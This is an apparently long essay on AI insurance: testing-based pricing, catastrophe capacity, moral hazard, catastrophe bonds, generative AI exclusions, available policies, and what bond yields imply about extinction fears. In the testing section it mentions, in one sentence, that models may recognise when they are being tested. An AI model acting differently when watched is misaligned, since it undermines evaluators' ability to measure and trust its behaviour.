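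To estimate the probability of a loss, testers run the system on tasks like those it will face and count its failures. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refunds a year, gets 4 out of 1,000 test cases wrong, and each error costs $50. The underwriter would expect 400 errors and a loss of $20,000 a year. Test results describe the current system, whereas old claims might involve a model that nobody uses any more.

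Audits add information about the people in charge of the system. Underwriters want to know whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how often staff override it, and what they do after an incident. Customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so an independent audit is better evidence. Some standards already require technical tests every quarter. PYMNTS expects premiums to depend increasingly on such controls, including limits on agents' permissions and steps that need human approval.

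The amount of use also matters, and a customer's revenue is a poor guide to it. Trout and colleagues' index of recorded AI incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by roughly 80% over the two years. The researchers warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and they think the largest losses from a single incident are growing. An insurer that looked only at the falling rate could charge too little for a rare, very large loss.

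Testing is much less useful for pricing a loss that has never happened. If a system completes n tests without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. If a system performs 1 million tasks a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the risk is about 1 in 100 million per task, and testers would need about 300 million runs without a disaster to show that it is no higher. Red teams can look for dangerous failures directly, but when they find one, the insurer still won't know how often it will happen in ordinary use. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them, as Anthropic concedes in its prospectus.

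Insurers use scenarios to price disasters that have never happened. A modeller describes an event, such as a day-long outage at a major AI provider, works out which policyholders it would hit and adds up their claims. Someone also has to judge how likely the event is. Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to include estimates of the loss that insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years, as existing scenarios for cyber catastrophes do. But nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same providers, tools and data, so even the list of affected policyholders would be partly guesswork.

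Insurers have sometimes judged such probabilities well. Early nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. On a $500 million policy, the two estimates imply expected losses of $1.25 million and $25,000 a year. Nuclear insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants themselves. Their record is an encouraging precedent for technical underwriting, though a reactor changes far less from year to year than an AI model does.

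Data on cyber attacks are another substitute for past losses, but an imperfect one. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who points out that an AI system can cause a loss through bad predictions or weak oversight when nobody has attacked it. Cyber data are therefore most useful for pricing hacks carried out with AI. In the four databases Eling examined, reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year. He cautions against treating these growth rates as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect wider adoption and changes in reporting. He recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios.

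### How large a loss private capital can absorb

An insurer can estimate the premium reasonably well and still lack the capital to pay the claims. Trout and colleagues sort AI catastrophes by the damage they cause.

| Damage | Expected private cover | Comparable US losses |
|---|---|---|
| From hundreds of millions to the low tens of billions of dollars | Possible, but the largest would strain private capacity | None given |
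| Up to about $50 billion | Limited | The CrowdStrike software outage of 2024, some tens of billions |
| Above about $50 billion | Almost none | The 9/11 attacks, about $150 billion; Covid-19, about $20 trillion |

These bands are forecasts, and insurers are still far from the top of the first one. For now, they control shared losses with exclusions and limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer a single large company billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards.

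Claims on the 50 policies that fail together would total $25 billion, which private insurers might just be able to pay. Before expenses, the premiums would be $2.25 billion a year, about a seventh of what the world now pays for all cyber insurance. Adding customers would not help, because each one would add another $500 million to the same disaster.

Total damage is a poor measure of what insurers would owe. Insurance covers only 1% to 10% of cyber losses across the economy, and at that rate a $50 billion AI disaster might lead to claims of $5 billion or less. Of the $150 billion that 9/11 cost the US, only about $56 billion was for lives and property, and most of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. If an AI disaster made companies everywhere stop using AI, much of the cost would similarly not be covered by any policy, so premiums would not include it.

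Above $50 billion, most of the capacity would have to come from governments, perhaps after a layer paid by the AI industry. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators have done. The members would have good reason to inspect one another because they would share the losses. But a mutual of five or six developers spreads risk over very few companies, and if they all train their models in similar ways, they may make similar mistakes.

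### Whether premiums can reward care

A premium could make AI safer, as well as reveal a price for its risk, if careful developers paid less. But insurance can also lead policyholders to take less care because someone else will pay for their losses, which is known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard.

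For the sceptical view, Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who have documented insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging policyholders to comply superficially or hide damaging information. Sceptics can also point out that careful developers pay lower premiums only if the insurer can tell they are careful. Suppose two developers each buy a $500 million policy. The careful one has a 0.5% yearly chance of a full loss, and the careless one has a 1.5% chance. Ignoring capital and expenses, an insurer that can't tell them apart charges each $5 million a year. The careless developer could become as safe as the other by spending $3 million a year, but its premium wouldn't fall. If the insurer could see the difference, the improvement would cut its premium by $5 million a year.

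The common premium also overcharges the careful developer by $2.5 million. If that developer drops its cover, the insurer is left with a customer that pays $5 million and costs it $7.5 million, a problem insurers call adverse selection.

One reply to the sceptics uses a distinction Trout takes from the economics of accidents. A driver's level of care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and their activity level is how many miles they drive. Care is often harder for an insurer to assess, and Trout thinks an insurer that can improve care can usually correct activity too. Even an insurer that can't judge care could charge by the amount of use. If each developer's system performs 1 billion tasks a year, a $5 million premium comes to half a cent a task, which gives the developer a reason to drop any task that earns less than that.

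This works only if the premium rises with use, because a fixed yearly fee affects whether a developer stays in business but not how many tasks its system performs. Even a charge based on use is too high for the careful developer, whose fair charge would be a quarter of a cent, and too low for the careless one, whose fair charge would be three-quarters of a cent. The careful developer therefore cuts back too much and the careless one too little. Total risk may still fall, so the reply is partly right, but the charge doesn't give anyone a reason to build a safer system.

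Insurers can sometimes directly measure how careful a company is. Trout and colleagues describe researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied widely between models of similar ability, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. An insurer could run the same test and adjust the premium for copyright claims. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on their engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

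The best evidence that such discounts reduce harm comes from medicine. Insurers and American anaesthetists pooled claims data to work out which practices were safest, and the insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted them. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many observers give the programme much of the credit. But the programme relied on data from many past claims, which don't exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

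The record in cyber insurance is mixed. In a German survey, losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. The insured companies may already have been more careful. Trout and colleagues also note that the gap between the best and worst quartiles of cyber insurers, measured by claims as a share of premiums, widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. They see this as evidence of good underwriting, but the comparison ranks insurers by their results, so luck produces some of the gap. An insurer can also do well by turning away risky customers without making any of them safer.

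Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, because competition does little to prevent them. He doesn't think this will happen by itself, so he proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual, and barring each from using an insurer it set up only for itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

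Even with a requirement like this, the size of the policy limits the incentive. In the first worked example, a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year had a social cost of $8 a year per user. If the developer had a $500 million policy, the insurer's expected loss from that catastrophe would be $50,000 a year, or 0.005 cents for each of the 1 billion users. A premium based on that policy could hardly discourage anyone from using the system.

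### Catastrophe bonds and pools

Investors outside the insurance industry could supply some of the missing capital and thereby put a public price on the risk. Singh explains in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that buyers of a catastrophe bond receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The insurer then uses that money to pay claims.

No catastrophe bond or insurance pool for harm done by AI systems appears to exist yet. Leung and colleagues, writing in May 2026, attribute the absence of bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger for payment. For example, a bond could pay an insurer if a provider's service fails for 12 hours, but an 11-hour failure might cost the insurer $200 million without triggering payment. A longer failure at a quiet time might trigger payment but do little damage. This risk of a mismatch between payment and loss is called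 basis risk. A pool would need a rule for which companies belong in it. Leung and colleagues expect neither bonds nor pools to form until insurers have more data on losses.

The closest existing instruments are bonds that cover large cyber attacks. Some of these would presumably pay out after an attack carried out with AI, so their yields may already include compensation for that risk, though nobody can separate it from the rest of the yield. Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*, reports the investment manager Man Group's view that existing bonds can cope with the disruption caused by Anthropic's model, but this is an investor's opinion and not a measured price.

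By early September 2026, nobody had issued a cyber catastrophe bond that year in the main market for institutional investors, according to *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026). Evans attributes this to wider conditions in the insurance market and treats AI as a factor for the future, so the lack of new bonds isn't evidence that investors were afraid of AI.

Singh reports that insurers are also considering bond issues of up to $1 billion to protect data centres, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. Even these plans are at an early stage, according to newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών*, which puts the insured value of a single large campus at $20–30 billion and the world's entire stock of catastrophe bonds at about $66 billion. The bonds' yields would mainly reflect the chance of such a disaster damaging the buildings. Bondholders would lose nothing if an AI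 system running inside caused a catastrophe elsewhere.

Some researchers hope that an AI catastrophe bond would pool investors' knowledge of the risk. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because AI companies know far more than investors do and someone would still have to pay for a detailed risk assessment. The capital is also expensive, since investors must put up the full amount in advance. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

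The yield would be hard to interpret, too. Suppose an AI catastrophe bond paid 9 percentage points a year more than a safe bond. If the chance of losing everything were 3% a year, about 3 points would cover the expected loss and 6 would be a risk premium. If the chance were 6%, about 6 points would cover the expected loss and 3 would be the premium. Analysts can take the probability of a hurricane loss from a model built on past storms, but they would have to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe themselves. They couldn't tell from the yield alone whether investors thought a catastrophe was likely or just disliked not knowing the odds.

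## What AI insurance can be bought, and what is excluded

Many businesses already have insurance for some AI losses because their ordinary policies cover injuries to outsiders, property damage or professional mistakes, and don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, as opposed to affirmative cover, which names AI losses as covered. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered silently, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

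An insurer can end silent cover with an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. By late 2026, dozens of US insurers had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses, while a few specialists were selling affirmative cover with low limits.

### What the exclusions remove

Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, with an edition date of January 2026. Three of these exclusions apply to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business harms outsiders.

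| Form | Claims it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims. Carrier Management (2026) reproduces Verisk's description of CG 35 08, which "excludes coverage for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content such as text, images or code, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. (Big "I" is an association of independent insurance agents.)

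An insurer's choice of form could show which losses it is worried about. An insurer worried about chatbots that defame people can use CG 40 48 and still cover deaths caused by AI, but one worried about those deaths needs one of the other two forms. Some insurers exclude AI from all general liability cover and others only from personal and advertising injury cover, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Without a count of each, we can't tell which concern is more common.

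An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI use can apply even when little of the work involved AI. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

Some insurers have written their own exclusions, and National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes several. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Hamilton Select's applies only if the policyholder used generative AI. If a firm passes on bad advice from a supplier's AI agent and a client sues, Berkley's wording would probably exclude the claim, but Hamilton's might not.

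A very broad AI exclusion can also fail in court. If it defines AI loosely enough to include predictive text, the policyholder can argue that the wording is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

### Filing an exclusion is not using it

An insurer usually has to file an exclusion form with each state's regulator before using it. The exclusion costs a customer money only if the insurer then attaches it to that customer's policy and refuses a claim because of it. Most published figures count filings, rather than policies that carry an exclusion or claims refused because of one.

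Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. According to Rosanes, however, a review by Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, found 4,078 filing records up to July 31 in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were already in force. The records also covered other kinds of insurance, including umbrella policies and cover for professional mistakes. The 2,369 figure therefore leaves out filings that were not yet in force and is not limited to general liability.

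The number of records is also not the number of policies or insurers. Each record applies to one state, so an insurer that files one form nationwide presumably creates about 50 records. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. Sixty insurers each filing one form in 50 jurisdictions would produce 3,000 records. "In force" presumably means that the insurer may now use the form, and doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies.

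The total could also be too low, because the review covered only insurers that must file their forms with the states. Other insurers can exclude AI without the exclusion appearing in state filings.

Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurance filings, looked at more than 40,000 forms filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%, so the filings don't represent thousands of independent judgements about AI. Insuraviews saw this concentration as a sign of ISO's influence. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, also told Carrier Management that ISO's forms "were the spark of this AI exclusion boom".

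Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" and gives several reasons for filing one early. In some states an insurer may use a form if the regulator doesn't object within a set time, so filing early starts the waiting period sooner. An insurer may also want the exclusion available for a few high-risk customers, or in case a court decision makes it necessary.

An insurer may file an AI exclusion without planning to use it. Ross (2026) relays a Financial Times report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims. But aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. A spokesman later told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, so its filing may not have reflected any particular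 decision about AI.

Regulators have rarely rejected insurers' requests. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that they had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insuraviews gives an approval rate of just over 41% for nearly the same period, but a rejection rate below 1%. The remaining requests were presumably still pending, so regulators would have approved at least 97% of those they had decided. When regulators objected, it was often because the wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI.

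Nobody seems to have measured how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. In the Bloomberg Law article, Hunton lawyers refer to the "limited rollout" of the exclusions so far. Aon's 90% shows that affirmative cover is rare, but it can't be used to estimate how common exclusions are, because it is a share of the AI risks that insurance covers and leaves out any that insurers have excluded.

CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity that can't be insured is effectively prohibited. So far the exclusions haven't had that effect, since the share of Ramp's business customers paying for AI was still rising in October. But most of those firms probably still have silent cover and haven't had to choose between AI and insurance. CSIS's argument will get a fairer test if insurers add the exclusions to many policies at renewal.

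### Policies on sale

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells insurance against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. CSIS reports that Munich Re evaluated one mortgage-screening tool itself and insures the tool's performance.

Testudo, a British startup with ties to the Lloyd's of London insurance market, covers companies against claims that their generative AI systems have caused harm. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross that it can quote a price within an hour, based on the model's supplier, the customer's industry and how the customer uses the model. Testudo also analyses US lawsuits to see where claims come from. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, also has backing from Lloyd's.

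Some established insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC put explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports that some cyber insurers have confirmed that their policies cover deepfake fraud and AI-enabled attacks. Fenwick regards cyber insurance as the most stable source of AI cover for now, but cyber policies were designed for data breaches and may not pay for harm caused by an AI system's answers.

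From January 1, 2027, Cowbell plans to sell a separate policy to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. Hunton's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes unusually broad cover. The policy could pay for misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and the cost of correcting an agent's output. It could also pay claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury and property damage, including some that ISO's broadest form would exclude.

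Affirmative policies also have gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a model the customer has declared, and only for its declared purpose. A company that switches models mid-year could lose its cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That could rule out most large language models, since even their developers can't fully explain how the models reach an answer.

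No insurer appears to have published a premium for any of these policies. Even one premium would put an upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If an insurer charged $1 million a year for a $50 million policy and expected at least to break even, it would have to put the annual chance of a full payout at 2% or less. Its actual estimate would be lower, since the premium also has to cover expenses and the cost of capital.

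But the insurer's estimate would have little to do with mass death, because Munich Re would owe at most $50 million on such a policy whether the insured system killed ten people or ten million. Its willingness to sell the policy shows that it can afford to lose $50 million, and its premium would reflect the chance of any loss large enough to reach the limit.

### The billions that developers can't buy

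The largest AI companies have the usual liability and cyber policies, but they want far more cover. Lewin-Smith, who sells AI insurance, told the Wall Street Journal that they would buy billions of dollars of it and could afford the premiums, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business gives him an interest in stressing the shortage. Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage at Marsh, agrees that capacity is too low but says this is changing.

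| Amount | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $25–50 million | Highest limits on specialist AI policies, per customer | CSIS |
| About $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover | CSIS |
| $400–500 million | Loss at one company that an Aon executive thinks insurers could absorb | aicentral |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors in 2025 | Ross |
| Billions | Cover the largest developers would buy | Hindustan Times |
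| $131.7 billion | Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | thezvi |
| Tens or even hundreds of billions | Legal liabilities the largest developers may be building up, according to specialist insurers | Hindustan Times |

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a $50 million policy would replace less than seven hours of revenue. A developer could combine policies from several insurers, but it would need 40 policies of $50 million each to reach $2 billion, and all 40 would have to pay in full for a single catastrophe.

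One reason a company with $131.7 billion wants a $50 million policy is that the policy reassures regulators and investors by showing that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to cover some of it. A developer might therefore pay more than the protection is worth, and the premium would then overstate the developer's own price for the risk.

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the registration statement for its share offering. According to CBS News, the company warned in it that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, would have the capacity or expertise to cover it. National Law Review quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

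The passage gives two separate reasons why cover may be unavailable, and more capital would solve only the lack of capacity.

Investors can sue a company that hides a risk, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. The passage alone is therefore weak evidence that insurers have refused Anthropic any particular coverage, but it fits what Lewin-Smith and Studer say about the market.

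Developers can also lose cover they have already bought. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary safety agreement between AI companies and the government. He said that if employees reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. The risk of losing this cover might make executives more careful, but it could also discourage them from asking for written reports.

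### Why insurers refuse

When an insurer refuses to cover a risk, the lowest premium it would accept is probably more than customers would pay. We can't tell from the refusal what that premium is or why it is so high. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different about the cover insurers would still sell.

| Explanation | What insurers would do if it were the main one |
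|---|---|
| The expected loss is high | Offer cover at a much higher price |
| Losses are too correlated | Cover individual customers, but limit the total that depends on any one model |
| The probability is too uncertain | Cover only systems they can test or inspect |
| Insurers want to sell separate cover | Remove AI from ordinary policies and offer the same protection in new ones |

The evidence for a high expected loss comes mainly from lawsuits. According to Testudo's data, the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI rose 137% between 2024 and 2025. Some claims are large. aicentral describes a Minnesota solar company that is seeking more than $110 million from Google because Google's AI search summaries invented a lawsuit against the company. AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims would "likely increase over time".

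However, AI use has grown even faster than the number of lawsuits, at about 350% a year on the index by Trout and colleagues. A high expected loss is also a reason for insurers to charge more rather than refuse cover. It may explain part of their behaviour, since Fenwick reports that some have raised premiums or begun asking more questions. But it can't explain why companies with billions in cash can't buy the cover they want at any price.

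Correlation explains that better, because it raises the capital an insurer needs much faster than it raises the expected loss. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He thinks they couldn't handle the losses if a fault in a widely used model produced thousands of claims at once.

Insurers filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main policy has run out. The share was similar for exclusions of all kinds in the Insuraviews data, at about 37% (5,498 of roughly 15,000). Insurers are treating AI much as they treat their other worries, which include human trafficking claims and the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. The 40% share could suggest that insurers are protecting themselves against very large claims first, but given this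 similarity it seems to offer him little support.

The exclusions are also much broader than insurers would need to guard against correlated losses alone. ISO's broadest form can exclude a contractor's faulty estimate, even though one faulty estimate doesn't usually make other contractors' estimates fail. An insurer worried only about shared failures could exclude just those, although insurers often can't tell a shared fault from a customer's own mistake.

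Uncertainty more easily explains the breadth of the exclusions. CSIS argues that the most basic problem is a lack of information, because insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether they have safeguards. According to Fenwick, insurers cite the opacity of AI systems and the difficulty of modelling losses, though they also cite large-scale harm.

The policies on sale also suggest that insurers are uncertain about the risk. Munich Re insured a tool it had evaluated, underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask how customers govern their AI, and some policies apply only to a named model. Naming the model clarifies what is covered but doesn't make two customers who use it any less likely to have failures at the same time. Low limits could be a response to either problem, since they protect an insurer from both correlated claims and its own bad estimates.

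There is also good evidence that some insurers plan to sell AI cover separately. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers are marketing AI policies while excluding AI from traditional ones, much as they did with pollution and cyber risks. Insuraviews expects insurers to start restoring cover for customers who disclose their AI use and let someone audit it.

Two facts suggest that insurers are doing more than clarifying their wording. Trades Coverage found no separate product from state-regulated insurers that would replace the cover contractors lose. Studer, in a letter to leading insurers, warned that AI exclusions would increase uncertainty about cover and the number of disputes. Marsh represents insurance buyers and says it will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposes the exclusions. Still, a clause that could depend on whether someone once used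 a chatbot for an estimate seems likely to cause disputes.

Insurers' uncertainty and their plan to sell separate cover best fit the evidence on why they exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Together, these reasons explain why an insurer would obtain an exclusion and then wait to see whether it needs it. For the billions in cover that AI developers want, the size and correlation of the losses matter more, and better policy wording would not supply the capital needed to cover them.

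### The precedent of cyber insurance

Insurers once covered many cyber losses silently too, because older policies didn't exclude them. CSIS dates the first narrow exclusions to the late 1990s and the separate specialty market for cyber insurance to the 2010s, and estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature.

AI insurance is developing faster than cyber insurance did. If Cowbell's policy goes on sale as planned, small businesses will be able to buy a separate AI policy about 18 months after ISO published its exclusions. But the order of events is less favourable to customers. Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard liability policy. With AI, some contractors may lose their silent cover before they can buy a replacement.

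Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for other AI risks, including agents. Studer accepts that agents and autonomous decisions create new risks that brokers and insurers will have to deal with together.

Cyber insurance is a more encouraging precedent for ordinary AI losses, such as an agent sending money to the wrong account, than for catastrophes. Insurers can collect data on ordinary losses, set prices and compete for customers. But even in a mature cyber market, they are still trying to avoid paying for one country's attack on another's infrastructure. Big "I" reports that insurers are now adding war exclusions, some of which extend to attacks by "cyber means". They filed most of these exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay the largest claims.

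## What bond yields reveal about expected catastrophe

Insurers can exclude an AI catastrophe from a policy or cap the payout, but bond investors can't do either. Someone who buys a 30-year government bond will get much of the money decades from now, and it will be worthless if nobody is alive to spend it. An investor who fears human extinction should therefore pay less for the bond, and so demand a higher yield.

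The yield on a long-term bond could reflect the chance of extinction as estimated by investors with their own money at stake. But it also depends on expected growth, inflation and the demand for safe investments, and AI could affect all of these.

### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

A discount factor is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. It is lower for states further in the future, because people are impatient, and for states in which people are richer, because an extra unit matters less to them. It is zero in a state where nobody is alive to consume.

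The price of a safe bond that makes a single payment is the probability-weighted average of the discount factor across all the states in which it might mature. Suppose investors who felt sure of surviving would pay 98 cents for a bond that pays a dollar next year. If they put the chance of extinction during the year at 1%, they would pay only 97 cents. That 1% chance raises the yield by about one percentage point, from about 2% to about 3%.

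No asset keeps its value after extinction, because nobody would be left to want it, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that extinction sets the return on both shares and bonds to −100%. An investor who fears extinction therefore can't hedge against it and can only save less and spend more now. If many people do this, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract the remaining savings.

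Fear of extinction would affect the yield unless investors ignored the chance of extinction altogether. This is true even if sensible people keep saving because their savings matter only if they survive. The example allows for such saving, since the investor still pays 97 cents.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to dangers to their own lives. Chow and colleagues describe a study in Malawi, where people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The people in these studies faced a much larger personal danger than most estimates of AI risk imply. They could also leave their savings to someone else, which would be impossible if AI killed everyone.

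Evidence about shared dangers is weaker. In their first statement of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish say that a few Cold War studies found that people who feared nuclear war saved less. In their 2023 paper, they say that most evidence of this kind shows such people saved more, so one of the descriptions is presumably wrong. Nuclear war would also leave survivors, who might need their savings.

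### The interest-rate formula

People who have saved the right amount gain nothing by saving one unit more. For a bond that pays one unit next year, this condition gives the price:

Price = e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × the expected value of (C₁/C₀)^(−γ)

C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption next year. If consumption growth has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), taking logarithms turns the price into a yearly real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

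r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

The example values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value | Effect on r, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Impatience, apart from any fear of death | 0.5% a year | +0.50 |
| δ | Yearly chance of extinction | 0.53% | +0.53 |
| g | Expected yearly growth in consumption | 1% | +2.00, after multiplying by γ |
| γ | Risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer | 2 | Included in the other rows |
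| σ² | Variance of growth | 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 2%) | −0.12 |

The interest rate in this example is 2.91%, or 2.38% without the danger of extinction. The last term is negative because people save more when they are uncertain, in case they turn out to be poor. Chow and colleagues write this term with γ² instead of γ(γ + 1) because they measure growth by its average logarithm. Both forms give the same interest rate.

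The value of a statistical life doesn't appear in the formula. Two investors who think extinction equally likely demand the same extra yield, no matter how much each would pay to prevent it. Bond yields can therefore provide some evidence of what investors believe, but not of what they would pay for safety.

### A 10% risk over 20 years

Suppose a 20-year inflation-linked bond pays $100 at maturity, and investors sure of surviving would want a return of 2% a year. They would pay $67.30 for it. Investors who think there is a 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures would pay 10% less, or $60.57. The yield is then 2.54%, so the danger adds about half a percentage point.

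| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Points added to the 20-year real yield | Extra yearly growth with the same effect, if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 3.47 | 1.73 |

These effects are small compared with ordinary movements in bond yields. The US ten-year real yield rose from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% by the end of the year, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. That rise was about five times what a 10% risk of extinction over 20 years would add. The 3% chance of extinction this century from the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, spread over 75 years, would add only 0.04 percentage points.

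Yields also depend on when the risk falls. If all of the 10% risk fell between years 10 and 20, the ten-year yield wouldn't change, but the rate for lending from year 10 to year 20 would rise by more than one percentage point. In principle, economists could therefore compare yields at different maturities to estimate when investors think the risk is highest.

In the first worked example, each person's 1 in 10 million yearly chance of dying would add only 0.00001 points to the yield. But a disaster that made survivors much poorer would lower the yield, because people would want savings to live on afterwards. With γ at 2, a person whose consumption halves values an extra dollar four times as much as before. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption therefore lowers the interest rate by about 3 points, while a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by 1. Investors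 who expected a 1% yearly chance of extinction and a one-third of 1% yearly chance of the lesser disaster would accept about the same yield as investors who expected neither.

### Why a high rate can't separate hope from fear

People who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save, so faster growth raises interest rates just as fear of death does. The last column of the table converts between the two effects. If the 20-year yield rose by half a percentage point because of AI, an economist couldn't tell whether investors now saw a 10% chance of extinction or expected annual growth to be about a quarter of a percentage point higher.

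Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can already consume as much as they like, could reduce the discount factor to zero, as extinction would. They therefore treat the two as a single "extreme outcome" after which bonds are worthless.

Growth might not make extra consumption less valuable, either because people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours or because AI keeps creating new goods worth buying. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that, in either case, the prospect of rapid growth would leave the real interest rate unchanged, while the prospect of extinction would still raise it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to treating "economic growth" as one thing. If these objections are right, a high rate is better evidence that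 investors fear extinction, and a low rate is weaker evidence that they don't expect growth.

### The argument from low interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the formula to argue about when transformative AI would arrive. They reasoned that such AI would bring either explosive growth or extinction, and that investors who expected it soon would demand very high real yields in either case. With γ at 1 and no uncertainty, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

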